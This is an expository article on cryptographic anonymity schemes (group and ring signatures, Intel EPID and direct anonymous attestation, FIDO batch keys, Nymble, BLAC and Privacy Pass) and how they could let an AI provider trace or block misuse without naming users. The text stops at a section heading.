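In a small example of the encryption, every result is the remainder after division by 23, and u = 9, v = 8 and h = 16. The opener's secrets are 3 and 5, since 9³ and 8⁵ both leave a remainder of 16. The nurse's credential is A = 13.

| | Random numbers α, β | T₁, T₂, T₃ | What the opener removes | Result |
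|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 2, 4 | 12, 2, 6 | 12³ × 2⁵ = 4 | 6 ÷ 4 = 13 |
| Second request | 7, 1 | 4, 8, 18 | 4³ × 8⁵ = 12 | 18 ÷ 12 = 13 |

(In this arithmetic, 6 ÷ 4 is 13 because 4 × 13 = 52, which leaves a remainder of 6.) The provider sees 12, 2, 6 and then 4, 8, 18. The two sets have nothing visible in common, but both open to 13. Real values are about 170 bits long, so nobody can find the secrets by trial and error.

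A signature takes up 192 bytes, compared with 128 for an ordinary signature of similar strength at the time, and it stays that length whether the group has ten thousand members or ten million. The size of the group is therefore limited by how many real people join.

Boneh and colleagues proved a slightly weaker form of anonymity, in which the attacker cannot ask for other signatures to be opened. They considered this restriction reasonable because access to the opener would probably be tightly controlled. It would be less reasonable if the opener handled thousands of requests a day from the same provider.

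In the basic version, the issuer knows every member's full credential and could sign as any of them. Boneh and colleagues also describe a version in which the nurse adds a secret number that the issuer never learns.

To expel a member, the issuer's side publishes that member's credential, and everyone else uses it to update their keys and the group public key. Publishing it doesn't expose the expelled member's earlier requests, because the proof of anonymity assumes that the attacker has all the members' keys. But until a provider updates, anyone who sees the published credential can use it to sign requests to that provider.

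### Everyone to the provider, one person to the opener

Based on the signature alone, the nurse has an anonymity set of 100,000 against the provider, the other subscribers and anyone who steals the provider's records. The association can identify her whenever it chooses, without anyone else noticing, so her anonymity set against it is effectively one. Adding a million subscribers would not change that. If the provider held the opening key instead, the scheme would not protect her from the provider.

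Changes in membership can shrink the larger set. Bellare and colleagues considered a rule under which a signature counts only while its signer is a member. The group public key then has to change whenever someone joins or leaves, and anyone can test an old signature against successive keys to find out when the signer joined and left. If 300 people joined in the first week of March and four of them left in the first week of June, a signature that is valid only between those weeks has four possible signers. Signatures could instead stay valid after the signer leaves, but then members must keep renewing their keys with the issuer.

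Ring signatures have no opener who can later reveal who signed. *How to Leak a Secret*, by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, describes a scheme in which a signer chooses any set of people that includes herself, then signs using her own secret key and the others' public keys. She needs no manager, no setup and no permission from the others. Nobody can expel a member either, because there is no fixed group.

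The signer therefore controls the size of her own anonymity set, and she can easily choose badly. If the nurse picks 99 strangers at random from a million people for each request, and an observer can tell from the text that two requests have the same author, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone besides her is in both rings. To avoid this, she would have to use the same ring every time, or a ring of everybody. The ring must also be plausible, because if a complaint about her ward comes from a ring of 99 fishermen and one nurse, most readers will guess that the nurse wrote it.

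Some later ring signature designs add an opener, a party that can identify the signer. Without one, ring signatures suit whistleblowers better than they suit a provider that wants to trace misuse.

### Limiting the opener

The simplest way to limit an opener is to divide its key among several parties. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* describes a scheme in which all the tracing managers must take part to open a signature, though they don't have to communicate with one another. The scheme can easily be adapted to require only some of the managers.

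Suppose there are five key-holders, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure. If any one of them could open signatures alone, the chance that at least one gives in would be 41%. Requiring three of the five to cooperate would lower the risk to about 0.9%, and requiring all five would lower it to 1 in 100,000. But if each key-holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a real case comes up, a scheme that needs all five would work only 59% of the time, compared with 99% for three of five.

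These figures assume that the key-holders fail independently, but often they would not. One court order might reach all of them, or one company might run all the servers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, make this criticism of earlier designs that split tracing among several identical servers. Their own design gives different jobs to different organisations. The sender's identity is encrypted in layers, and the regulator, a moderator and the platform must each remove one. The platform can see a name only after enough recipients have reported the message, the regulator has found it on a list of prohibited content, and the moderator has read it and agreed.

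If any one of the platform, regulator, moderator or recipients were honest, that would be enough to prevent abuse of tracing, even if all the others colluded. Wang and colleagues rule out a scheme that is safe even if everyone except the sender colludes, because someone other than the sender must be able to do the tracing.

#### Making the opener show whom it traced

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) assumes that no central party can be trusted with a key that opens everything. In its accountable tracing signatures, an authority decides in advance which users it can trace and must later prove which ones they were.

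Each signature contains the user's identity, encrypted with a key in the user's certificate. Certificates last for a fixed period, such as a month, and the authority issues a new one when the user renews. If the authority wants to trace a user, it puts in her certificate a disguised copy of a key that lets it decrypt her identity. Everyone else's certificate contains a disguised copy of a key that doesn't. Users can't tell which they have. When the authority later reveals the random numbers it used for the disguise, each user can check whether she was traceable during that period.

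If the authority can trace 50 of the 100,000 subscribers, it can open the nurse's signature only if she is one of them. Otherwise, any of 99,949 other subscribers could have signed. In the ordinary version, the authority can trace only what a user does after it marks her certificate, as with a wiretap. Kohlweiss and Miers also describe a version that can trace earlier messages.

The scheme does not prevent the authority from tracing all 100,000 users, but the authority would have to admit the tracing afterwards. That should deter mass surveillance by an authority that cares about its reputation or fears the courts. It does less to protect a user whose secret is already out by the time she learns of the tracing.

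#### Opening only for listed content

A stricter approach makes it impossible to identify who made most signatures. In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, Bartusek, Garg and colleagues propose set pre-constrained group signatures for encrypted messaging services, where the operator cannot read the messages. The operator builds a list of illegal items, such as known images of child sexual abuse, into the group public key. It can identify the sender of anything on the list, but not the sender of anything else.

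To join, a user picks a secret number, derives a public identity from it and gets the operator to sign that identity. When the user sends a message, their device encrypts the identity so that the operator's key can decrypt it only if the message is on the list. The device also attaches a proof that it did this correctly with a signed identity. If a recipient reports the message, the operator tries to decrypt the identity. If the message is not on the list, decryption fails and the sender's anonymity set is still the whole group, even to the operator, unless something other than the encrypted identity and proof reveals the sender.

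If the operator could list any message, it could trace any user, as an ordinary opener can. A third party, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, therefore has to approve the list. Users can check that the public key contains only approved items without seeing the items themselves. The scheme can also require approval from several organisations, in which case the protection fails only if the operator and all of them collude during setup.

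In tests, signing and checking took tens of milliseconds, and each signature was about 3.5 kilobytes, less than 1% of the size of a typical image. A longer list makes the public key larger but does not slow signing.

Wang and colleagues point out a timing problem with this design. The device ties the sender's identity to the list when the message is sent, but most harmful messages are added to the list only after they have started to spread. Bartusek and colleagues say the simplest way to add items is to repeat the setup and send everyone a new key, but this doesn't help with messages already sent. Wang and colleagues' scheme checks each message against the current list when someone reports it. This catches older messages, but a dishonest regulator could then add an innocent message to the list after it was sent, so the scheme needs the moderator.

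### Waiting for several reports

A single match may be a mistake, so some designs keep the sender hidden until several reports have come in. *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025; revised July 2026) proposes signatures whose signer stays anonymous until people have reported k distinct illegitimate items.

Despite the name, this k is the number of reports needed to trace a user, not the size of the group the user hides in. In a group of 100,000 with k = 5, a user with four reported items still has an anonymity set of 100,000 for tracing purposes. After the fifth report, the set shrinks to one. In a group of six with the same k, a user never has more than five others to hide among.

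The difficulty is that the tracer has to find k reported items from the same person without being able to tell whose they are. One solution is for the user's device to keep a record of what it has signed, but then a phone and a laptop must stay in step, and a lost record causes trouble. Earlier schemes without such a record take a number of steps that grows as nᵏ, where n is the number of signatures, roughly the cost of trying every possible combination of k signatures. Banerjee and colleagues offer two alternatives:

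| Scheme | Steps grow with | For a million signatures and k = 3 | Time at a million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier schemes without a record | nᵏ | 10¹⁸ | About 32,000 years |
| New scheme, unlinkable | n²k | 3 × 10¹² | About 35 days |
| New scheme, linkable | n + k | 10⁶ | About 1 second |

The times are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. They also depend heavily on how many signatures the tracer has to search. With 1,000 signatures and k = 3, even the slowest method would finish in about 17 minutes, but with k = 10 it would again be impractical.

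The fast scheme gives up unlinkability for speed, which exposes honest users to intersection attacks. If each person is online 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, ten linked requests leave fewer than one innocent candidate out of 100,000, even if nobody has reported anything. Whether a scheme can be fast and unlinkable without keeping a record on the user's device is an open problem.

Banerjee and colleagues also combine the threshold with a fixed list, so the opener needs k distinct items from that list.

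A tracing threshold protects users only if the reports it counts are genuine. Some messaging schemes count the recipients who report one message, rather than the sender's distinct items. Wang and colleagues warn that a platform can invent as many recipients as it needs, and they consider this weakness inherent in any such threshold. Planted accounts weaken a published cluster in the same way.

### What would carry over to AI requests

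Joining, signing, checking and opening don't depend on what a message contains, so they would work for AI requests, as would dividing the opening key. A 192-byte signature is shorter than many prompts, and a modern connection can easily carry even a 3.5-kilobyte one.

Rules that decide in advance what the opener may open are much harder to transfer to AI use. An illegal image stays much the same as people pass it on, and software can recognise slightly altered copies. Somebody who wants help with malware can phrase the request in endless ways, most of which will never have appeared on any list. The exceptions are exact copies, such as known illegal images uploaded to a model, or a prompt that many accounts reuse, like the one for explicit role-play that Anthropic found with Clio. But users could keep a prompt from matching the list by changing a few words.

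A published rule might cover more than a list. In *Lacan*, a protocol for anonymous networks (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026), the sender and receiver agree on a "contract", a test that returns yes or no for any message, such as whether it contains a word from a public blocklist. A trusted verifier helps to identify the sender only if a message fails the test. Anyone must be able to run the test and get the same answer, so *Lacan* excludes rules that are ambiguous or depend on a secret. The receiver can change the rule, but can't apply the new version to earlier communications.

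Under such a rule, a user would know exactly what could end her anonymity. But an AI provider's nearest equivalent is an automatic classifier that flags dangerous requests. The classifier would not qualify as a contract if the provider kept it secret, but publishing it would let people planning harm rewrite their requests in private until they passed. A classifier that checks one message at a time would also miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions.

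Lacan uses one group signature for a whole session instead of one for each packet of data. An AI service could do the same for a conversation, which would let the provider see how the questions fit together without linking them to the user's other conversations. To keep the two topics unlinked, a nurse would have to ask about her ward and her divorce in separate conversations.

Lacan uses traceable signatures, a variant of group signatures in which the opener can release a value that identifies all of one member's signatures. With ordinary group signatures, the opener would have to open every member's signatures to find a suspect's other requests. Traceable signatures keep the other members anonymous, but they expose all of the suspect's requests, including those that broke no rule.

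The scheme of Kohlweiss and Miers transfers poorly to AI monitoring for another reason. The authority has to name the person it wants to trace, while an AI provider usually starts with a worrying request and no name. The scheme could help with a suspect whom the police had found by other means.

A system with a report threshold must define what counts as a distinct item. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the nurse's question about a sedative, the model refuses to answer, and she rephrases it four times. She may then have five flagged requests, enough to reach a threshold of five, though she has asked only one question. But a person who needs just one dangerous answer may never reach the threshold. Someone with ten memberships could make four flagged requests with each, 40 in total, without being traced, unless checks at joining limit each person to one membership.

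AI use also has no independent reporter. An encrypted messaging platform depends on recipients to report the messages they receive, but an AI provider reads the requests itself, so the same company could flag a request and then ask for the name behind it.

The moderator is therefore the part of the messaging designs that would best suit AI requests. Reviewers outside the provider could read a flagged request without knowing who sent it, and the key-holders would open the signature only if the reviewers agreed. This would work for misuse that nobody had foreseen, but it would let more people read the request. If the request mentioned the nurse's ward and hospital, the reviewers might recognise her before anyone asked the key-holders to open the signature.

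## What happened when computer chips were made anonymous within a group?

Chip makers have also had to hide individual machines within a group. Their design resembles a group signature without an opener, the party who can identify the signer. Intel began building a version of it into its products in 2008, and billions of chips now include it.

A film service might send films only to computers whose security chips prevent copying. Because a program could imitate such a chip, the chip has to prove that it is genuine. Its maker could give each chip its own certificate, but Brickell and Li point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* that the certificate would uniquely identify the device. If the nurse's laptop showed the same certificate to her bank, a film service and an AI provider, anyone who combined their records would know that one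 machine had visited all three.

### A proof without a serial number

In 2004 Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP proposed direct anonymous attestation, which proves that a chip is genuine without showing which chip it is. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted it for the trusted platform module, a small chip that stores a computer's keys. It works like this:

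1. The chip picks a secret number, f, which never leaves it.
2. To join the group, the chip contacts the issuer, usually its maker. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it, which gives the chip a credential.
3. To attest, the chip sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a secret with a valid credential.
4. The chip adds a pseudonym. It takes a number B, called the base, and computes B to the power f. A website that wants to recognise returning chips can fix the base. Otherwise the chip picks a new one each time.
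5. If somebody extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, websites put it on a list. They raise the base of each new signature to every listed secret, and reject the signature if a result matches its pseudonym.

A small example shows how the pseudonyms behave. The secret is 7, and every result is the remainder after division by 23:

| Visit | Base | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, first visit | 4 | 8 |
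| Bank, second visit | 4 | 8 |
| Film service | 9 | 4 |
| News site, first visit | 2 (random) | 13 |
| News site, second visit | 3 (random) | 2 |

The bank can see that the same chip visited twice. With numbers of realistic length, the bank and the film service cannot tell that their pseudonyms belong to one chip, and the news site cannot link its two visits. Chen's *Direct Anonymous Attestation* describes this as the user's choice whether a particular website may link her signatures.

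Nobody, including the issuer, has a key that can reveal who made a signature, so a court could not force the chip's maker to name the signer. However, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed that corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy in the first version because it left too much work to the computer around the chip.

The anonymity also ends if the secret gets out. Anyone who learns that it is 7 can raise the five bases in the table to the seventh power and recognise all five visits. Brickell and Li kept this property deliberately, to penalise a chip that somebody has broken into. They argue that the issuer cannot abuse this property, since the issuer doesn't know a secret until an attacker reveals it. But the penalty would also affect an honest owner whose chip a thief had broken into.

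### Banning a chip that nobody can name

A list of published secrets does not help against a thief who keeps the secret private. Brickell and Li describe an attacker who uses one extracted secret to obtain a film-decryption key and builds that key into a copying program. Investigators who find the program can work out which signature was used to obtain the film key. Under direct anonymous attestation, they could do little with that signature unless the film service had used a fixed base, which would have made each customer's visits linkable.

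Brickell and Li designed Enhanced Privacy ID, or EPID, to solve this. The revocation manager, who may also be the issuer, puts the suspect signature on a list. Every chip that signs afterwards must prove in zero knowledge that its own secret did not produce any signature on the list. Suppose the suspect signature is the film service's entry in the table, with base 9 and pseudonym 4. A chip whose secret is 5 would get 8 from that base, so it can complete the proof without revealing its secret. The chip whose secret is 7 would get 4, so it can't complete the proof. The manager can therefore ban a chip without learning which one it is, and the other chips remain as anonymous as before.

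Brickell and Li rejected the simpler option of an opener, who could trace any signature at any time without the user's knowledge. In EPID, the chip receives the revocation list before it signs, so the device can tell its owner whether it is listed. If it is not, the owner knows that nobody can trace her. Kohlweiss and Miers later offered a weaker assurance, in which users find out only afterwards whether the authority could trace them.

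An issuer can still use revocation to single out a person if it prepares in advance. One use proposed in *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, is a government identity card that proves only the holder's age. The government records one pseudonym when it issues each card. If it later wants to watch for someone, it adds that person's pseudonym to the revocation list, and the card can no longer prove that it isn't on the list. The card would detect this, but its policy would determine when to tell the holder.

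The proofs also take time. According to the slides, each signature on the list takes under 10 milliseconds, so a list of 1,000 could add up to ten seconds to every attestation. Brickell and Li expected lists to stay short, because a device needs to be revoked only if somebody has extracted its key, not when its owner sells or loses it. If a list grows too long, the issuer can move the chips in good standing to a new group. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) still treat the growing list as the main difficulty in building a version that resists quantum computers.

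### Groups of millions

According to Intel's 2016 paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, a group typically contains millions of devices, each with its own private key corresponding to one shared public key. The paper reports more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials issued since 2008, while Intel elsewhere gives 4.5 billion.

The mathematics did not set this size, because a design that IACR (2024), a cryptographers' association, lists among its new papers allows groups of up to 2⁶⁰ members, more than a hundred million for every person alive.

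A website has to know which group a signature belongs to in order to check it, so the group number reveals something about the device. If Intel had divided 2.5 billion credentials into groups of a million, there would be 2,500 groups, and the group number would provide about 11 bits of information. A film service with 100,000 customers would then have about 40 in each group, so a device's anonymity set on that service would be about 40, even though its group has a million members.

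Against Intel, the protection was weaker than the design suggests. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, examined how Intel used EPID in SGX, a feature that runs a program in a sealed part of the processor. SGX uses attestation to show a distant user that a program really is running inside one. Swami found several departures from the promise of anonymity:

- Each chip joined the group with a permanent identifier that Intel could recognise.
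- The chip encrypted its signatures so that only Intel's own service could check them. Intel therefore saw every attestation, along with a number that identified the company asking for it.
- During joining, the chip sent Intel an encrypted copy of its secret. Intel said it did not keep the root key needed to decrypt this copy, but Swami advised users to assume that it could.

Joining under a permanent identifier does not by itself break a chip's anonymity. In Brickell and Li's proof, an attacker can act as the issuer and know exactly which chips have joined, but still cannot connect a signature to one of them. The proof assumes that the attacker does not know those chips' secrets. If Intel could decrypt its copies of those secrets, it could test each signature against them, and a chip's anonymity set against Intel would contain only that chip. Swami did not show that Intel had done this.

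### Why FIDO settled on 100,000

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, sets standards for signing in to websites with a hardware device instead of a password. According to Powers, in *The Truth About Attestation*, such a device creates a new pair of keys for every service, so two websites cannot use the keys to link a user's accounts. But a website may also check what kind of device is being used, in which case the device sends an attestation certificate. If each device had its own certificate, it would work like a serial number, and websites could again recognize the device.

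FIDO's solution, which needs no new cryptography, is for at least 100,000 devices to share the same attestation key and certificate. Yubico, which makes such devices, describes this in *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata* as guidance meant to keep websites from identifying a user by the certificate.

This rule is one of the few that give an explicit number for an anonymity set, and it comes with reasons for not going lower or much higher. In a discussion of the web's sign-in standard, Ackermann (2019) proposed making batches large enough to preserve privacy and small enough that a leaked key affects as few users as possible. In another message, Ackermann gave the example of a manufacturer that puts one key in ten million devices. If someone extracts the key from one device, the manufacturer has to revoke all ten million.

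If a manufacturer sells ten million devices, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking its key, about ten keys will leak.

| Devices sharing one key | Chance that a given batch leaks | Devices to revoke, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 950,000 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 10,000,000 |

A batch a hundred times larger hides each user among a hundred times as many devices but causes nearly a hundred times as many revocations. The figures would be worse if a flaw affected every device of one model, as such flaws usually do. The calculation doesn't identify 100,000 as the right size. Ackermann wrote that FIDO considered that size enough to reduce the privacy risk.

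The minimum applies to the number of devices made, but the nurse's anonymity on a website depends on how many of its users have devices from her batch. Suppose 2,000 members of a medical forum sign in with such devices, split equally among 100 batches. The certificate alone would narrow down who wrote the nurse's posts to about 20 members. On a forum for her hospital, she might be the only person with a device from her batch. She would be safer if the site never asked for attestation.

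The rule also depends on manufacturers following it. Langley, an engineer at Google, reported that some devices whose makers claimed FIDO certification had certificates that caused a privacy problem. Google planned to have its Chrome browser replace those certificates with random ones before websites could see them.

### One leaked key

When each device in a group has its own key, a leak should be less serious than in a FIDO batch, because only one chip's key has to be revoked. This holds only if somebody can find the leaked key.

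In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX chips and used them to produce false attestations that passed as genuine. Their paper, *Foreshadow*, says the extracted keys affect millions of devices. Schneier explains in *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX* that a report cannot be linked to the chip that signed it, so a single compromised machine is enough to erode trust in all of them. A second attack, SGAxe, had the same result in 2020. The researchers behind it told The Hacker News (2020) that nobody could then trust results said to come from a protected program on an affected machine.

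Anonymity also hides anyone who steals a chip's key. If a thief signs 10,000 false reports with one stolen key, using a new random base each time, the reports look like they came from 10,000 different chips. A bank would investigate if it saw a single chip register 10,000 accounts, but here it can't tell that the accounts share a key.

EPID's second kind of revocation helps less here than in the film example. A copying program on the internet is evidence that somebody misused a particular signature, but a false claim that a program ran in a sealed part of a chip may leave no such evidence. Swami adds that a thief can keep signing until the revocation manager catches up, and that the manager has to list every suspicious signature because it cannot tell which ones came from the same key.

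The issuer can also revoke the whole group, which stops the thief but shuts out every honest member. Companies that depend on the chips must likewise choose between refusing customers whose machines may be vulnerable and accepting reports that may be false.

Brickell and Li had anticipated part of the problem, warning in their slides that one extracted key could open many accounts at the same institution if chips used random bases. They recommended a fixed base for registering an account, so that each key could register only once. A bank could keep its base permanently, while a film service could change it daily. A stolen key could then open only one account a day at the film service. The service could link an honest customer's activity only within a day, so it would learn very little about the customer's habits, but it could still notice a key in heavy use.

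### Back to a certificate for every chip

Intel's newer server processors don't use EPID. Each has its own certificate, which includes an identifier for that particular machine. In 2022, Intel said it made the change because data centre customers preferred ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and let them rely less on Intel's infrastructure. With EPID, every check had gone through Intel. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the service that checked EPID attestations for SGX.

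Intel's explanation mentioned neither leaked keys nor privacy. Anonymity mattered when the chip was in the nurse's laptop and the observer was a website. In a data centre, the chip belongs to a company that rents out computing power, and the observer is a customer who wants to verify the machine. If the nurse's phone checks the certificate of a server that runs an AI model, the check identifies the server but reveals nothing new about her to it.

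The other large makers also identify their chips. AMD's server processors can sign attestations with either a key unique to the chip or a key that AMD issues to the cloud provider. With the provider's key, the attestation shows which provider runs the server but need not show which server it was. Nvidia gives each of its data centre AI chips its own key and certificate.

| Design | Anonymity set against whoever checks | What a thief can do with one leaked key |
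|---|---|---|
| Shared batch key (FIDO) | At least 100,000 devices | Pose as the batch until the maker revokes all of it |
| Anonymous attestation, random base | The group, typically millions at Intel | Pose as any number of members |
| Anonymous attestation, fixed base | The group, but repeat visits are linkable | Pose as one member per website |
| Key held by a cloud provider | The provider's servers | Pose as any of those servers |
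| Certificate for each chip | One | Pose as that chip |

A certificate for each chip doesn't prevent anyone from stealing its signing key, but it makes the thief easier to catch, because all the false reports carry the same identifier. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to a server could take its signing keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one team forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, and Intel's checks gave it the highest level of trust. According to SC Media, keys obtained this way could also undermine the protection of AI work on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, and neither plans a fix.

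### Registers of chips and buildings

If whoever holds a server can forge its reports, the customer needs to know who holds it. An ordinary attestation does not include this. Somebody could take a server home, extract its key and produce reports that look as if they came from a guarded data centre. Several projects therefore connect a chip's identity to a place or an operator:

- Google keeps a public register of its own machines. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain software, explains that a customer can take the identifier from an Intel attestation and look up whether the machine is Google's.
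- The Proof of Cloud Alliance runs a register that covers more than one company. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that it matches hardware identifiers to the verified facilities where the servers run, and that several members must check and sign each entry.
- Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine.
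- The scheme in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines two signatures, one that goes back to the chip's maker and one to the owner of the data centre.

With EPID, an observer could not tell which of millions of machines had produced a report. With the alliance's register, a single report can reveal which building the machine is in. The register's entries are meant to be permanent, so two reports from the same machine remain linkable for as long as it keeps its identifier. Google's register reveals only whether a machine belongs to Google. Intel's format lets an operator limit the linking by resetting the machine to its factory state, which gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsements.

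None of these registers lists the people who rent the machines. But the operator knows who rented which server and when, so a court with an attestation and the operator's billing records could identify the customer.

### AI chips that report on themselves

Governments that restrict exports of advanced AI chips want to know where the chips end up, and some proposals would also have chips report what they are computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location.

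One way to check a chip's location is to time its signed reply to a server's challenge. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip has to sign the reply, or any computer near the server could answer for it.

The 2025 attacks are a bigger problem for such reports than for cloud customers. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a neutral third party because it assumes that an attack on its own machines would ruin the data centre's reputation. A company that must report its chips' location or workload has a stake in the result and keeps the machines in its own building. If it can extract a key, it can forge reports that satisfy the regulator. Inspectors could visit in person, but that would also reveal who owns the chips.

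Direct anonymous attestation could hide individual chips from the regulator, but its fully unlinkable form would make counting them impossible. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and secretly sells 1,000 abroad. If the regulator sends out 10,000 challenges and the replies are unlinkable, the remaining 9,000 chips can answer them all. Using a fixed base for each audit would prevent this, because every chip would have exactly one pseudonym per audit and the regulator would count only 9,000. The base would change at the next audit, so nobody could connect a chip's new pseudonym with its old one. The regulator could also detect the use of a stolen key if the key's owner answered in the same audit, because the same pseudonym would appear twice.

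Making a chip anonymous within a group hides which chip sent a report, but the company that owns the chip usually cares more about hiding itself. Most advanced AI chips belong to a small number of firms. Suppose there are a million such chips, that five companies own 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of them, and that 50 smaller companies own 1,000 chips each. An anonymous report from one chip then has an anonymity set of a million chips, but those chips have only 55 owners. If every chip is equally likely to have sent the report, the effective size of the set of owners is about six, and an observer who guesses the largest company is right 30% of the time.

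The small companies have much more privacy, since the chance that a report came from any given one of them is one in a thousand. But a company loses this protection if the report includes the chip's location and the company is the only owner in the area.

A workload report would narrow the set further. If it shows that one job used 100,000 chips, only the four largest companies could have run it. An attestation also normally includes a fingerprint of the software. A company that writes its own training code has a unique fingerprint, so its anonymity set is one even if the signature is perfectly anonymous. Reporting only whether the job stayed below a legal limit could protect the company better.

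A regulator that finds 1,000 chips missing will also need to know whose they were. If all owners' chips are in one large group, the regulator learns only that chips are missing somewhere. If each company has its own group, the regulator knows which company to ask, but every signature identifies that company. A workable scheme would probably identify the owner and hide which of its chips did which job, much as AMD's provider-held key already can for a cloud company's servers. That would protect commercial details, such as how a company divides its work among its machines, but it wouldn't hide from the regulator that the company owns the chips.

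## Can misuse be stopped without naming the user?

Intel's chips could prove that they were not on a list of banned chips, so Intel could block a chip without knowing which one it was. At about the same time, other researchers applied the same idea to people. Without learning anyone's name, an AI provider could use it to limit how much each user does, notice that several requests came from one user, or refuse someone further service.

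### Blocking someone nobody can name

Websites that allow anonymous visitors have long had this problem. Vandals reached Wikipedia through Tor, and because the site could not tell one Tor user from another, it blocked them all. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, designed a way to block only the vandal:

1. The user shows her internet address to a "pseudonym manager", which gives her a pseudonym for the day. It does not learn which sites she plans to visit.
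2. Through Tor, she takes the pseudonym to a separate "Nymble manager" and names a site. She receives one ticket for each five-minute period of the day, 288 in all. This manager knows the pseudonym and the site, but not her address.
3. She shows the site a ticket when she connects. Her tickets look unrelated to one another.
4. If she defaces a page, the site sends that ticket to the Nymble manager and gets back a number from which it can calculate all her later tickets for that day. It refuses those.

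The calculation only works forwards, so the site cannot connect the vandal's earlier visits to each other. Blocking her therefore doesn't expose what she did before, and a site can safely block people on a judgement call. That suits an AI provider, because misuse is as hard to define exactly as a bad Wikipedia edit. Before showing a ticket, the user can also download the blocklist and disconnect if she is on it. The system resets each day.

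The site checked a ticket against 500 blocked users in less than a millisecond. The weakness is that if the two managers share their records, they know who visited which site, and the user's anonymity set against them is one. Internet addresses also don't identify people reliably, because someone with several addresses can come back after a block, and a stranger who later receives a blocked address is shut out.

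In *BLAC*, Tsang, Au and colleagues removed the managers' power to link anyone. Each time a user signs in, her device makes a ticket from a new random number and a secret key, and the provider stores it with the session record. If staff decide days later that the session was abusive, they add its ticket to a blocklist. From then on, everyone who signs in must prove, as Intel's chips did, that their key made none of the listed tickets. Nobody can tell who the abuser is, not even the organisation that enrolled the users.

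The cost of this proof grows in step with the list:

| Entries on the blocklist | Time to sign in | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 seconds | – |
| 400 | 1.2 seconds | about 110 KB |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 28 seconds | about 2.7 MB |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | about 5 minutes | about 27 MB |

Tsang and colleagues measured the first two rows on a two-core desktop computer and published them in 2010. Modern machines are much faster, and the work divides well among processor cores, but a list ten times longer still takes ten times the work. They estimated that an eight-core machine could check two sign-ins a second against 1,600 entries. That would have been enough for English Wikipedia, which averaged about two edits a second in March 2007. A chatbot that receives 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume in 2025, handles about 29,000 a second and would need about 14,500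 of those machines. Signing in once per conversation would reduce the load. Later designs also give regular users a token at one sign-in that shortens the proof at the next.

BLAC can also allow for mistakes. If a provider sets the limit at three strikes, for example, a user with two entries on the list can still sign in as anonymously as a user with none. A user who reaches the limit is blocked but not identified, whereas some group signatures identify a user who reaches a threshold of reports.

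Sharing blocklists between providers can reveal which other services a person has used. Tsang and colleagues imagine that Wikipedia adds only YouTube's tickets to its list. If an anonymous person then fails to sign in, Wikipedia knows that the person has used YouTube. Two AI companies that pooled their lists would learn the same about each other's customers. A single abuser could also open hundreds of sessions at once, misbehave in all of them and add hundreds of entries, which would slow down sign-in for everyone else. A blocklist therefore also needs a limit on how often each person can sign in.

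### Tokens and the people who share them

Privacy Pass is a simpler way to set such a limit. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how a user might receive 100 tokens an hour and spend one on each request. The tokens carry blind signatures, so spending one does not reveal who received it. The site checks that nobody has spent the token before. Mao and colleagues' anonymous sign-in for language models has two versions, one that gives subscribers unlimited requests for a fixed period and one that gives pay-per-use customers a set number of requests or amount of text.

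Once a user has her tokens, the issuer cannot take them back. If the provider sees that one request is part of an attack, it can refuse that request, but the attacker can still use the remaining tokens.

A user hides only among people whose tokens look like hers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, warned about this in its June 2024 description of Privacy Pass. Suppose 100,000 people use an anonymous AI service. If there are eight types of token and people use them equally, each user hides among 12,500, because the token's type gives the provider three bits of information. If 93% of people use one type and 1% use each of the others, the majority lose very little privacy, but each of the other users hides among only 1,000.

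Eight issuers can be much worse for privacy than eight types of token. A provider that accepts tokens from all eight issuers can ask a visitor for one from each and see which she has. Each answer reveals up to one bit about her. If the 256 possible combinations were equally common, each would cover about 390 of the 100,000 users, but a rare combination could belong to one person.

An issuer can track someone without using eight types, by marking only her tokens or signing them with a key it uses only for her. The IETF therefore recommends that users' software accept only a few issuers and keys, and check that it received the same key as everyone else. Issuers still have to change keys regularly in case a thief has copied one, and each change separates people with old tokens from people with new ones. Limiting the number of issuers to protect privacy also gives those few a lot of power.

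Timing can shrink the set further. If 100 people a minute collect tokens and the nurse uses hers three seconds after collecting it, she hides among about five people. She would be better off collecting a batch in advance.

### One credential with a limit inside

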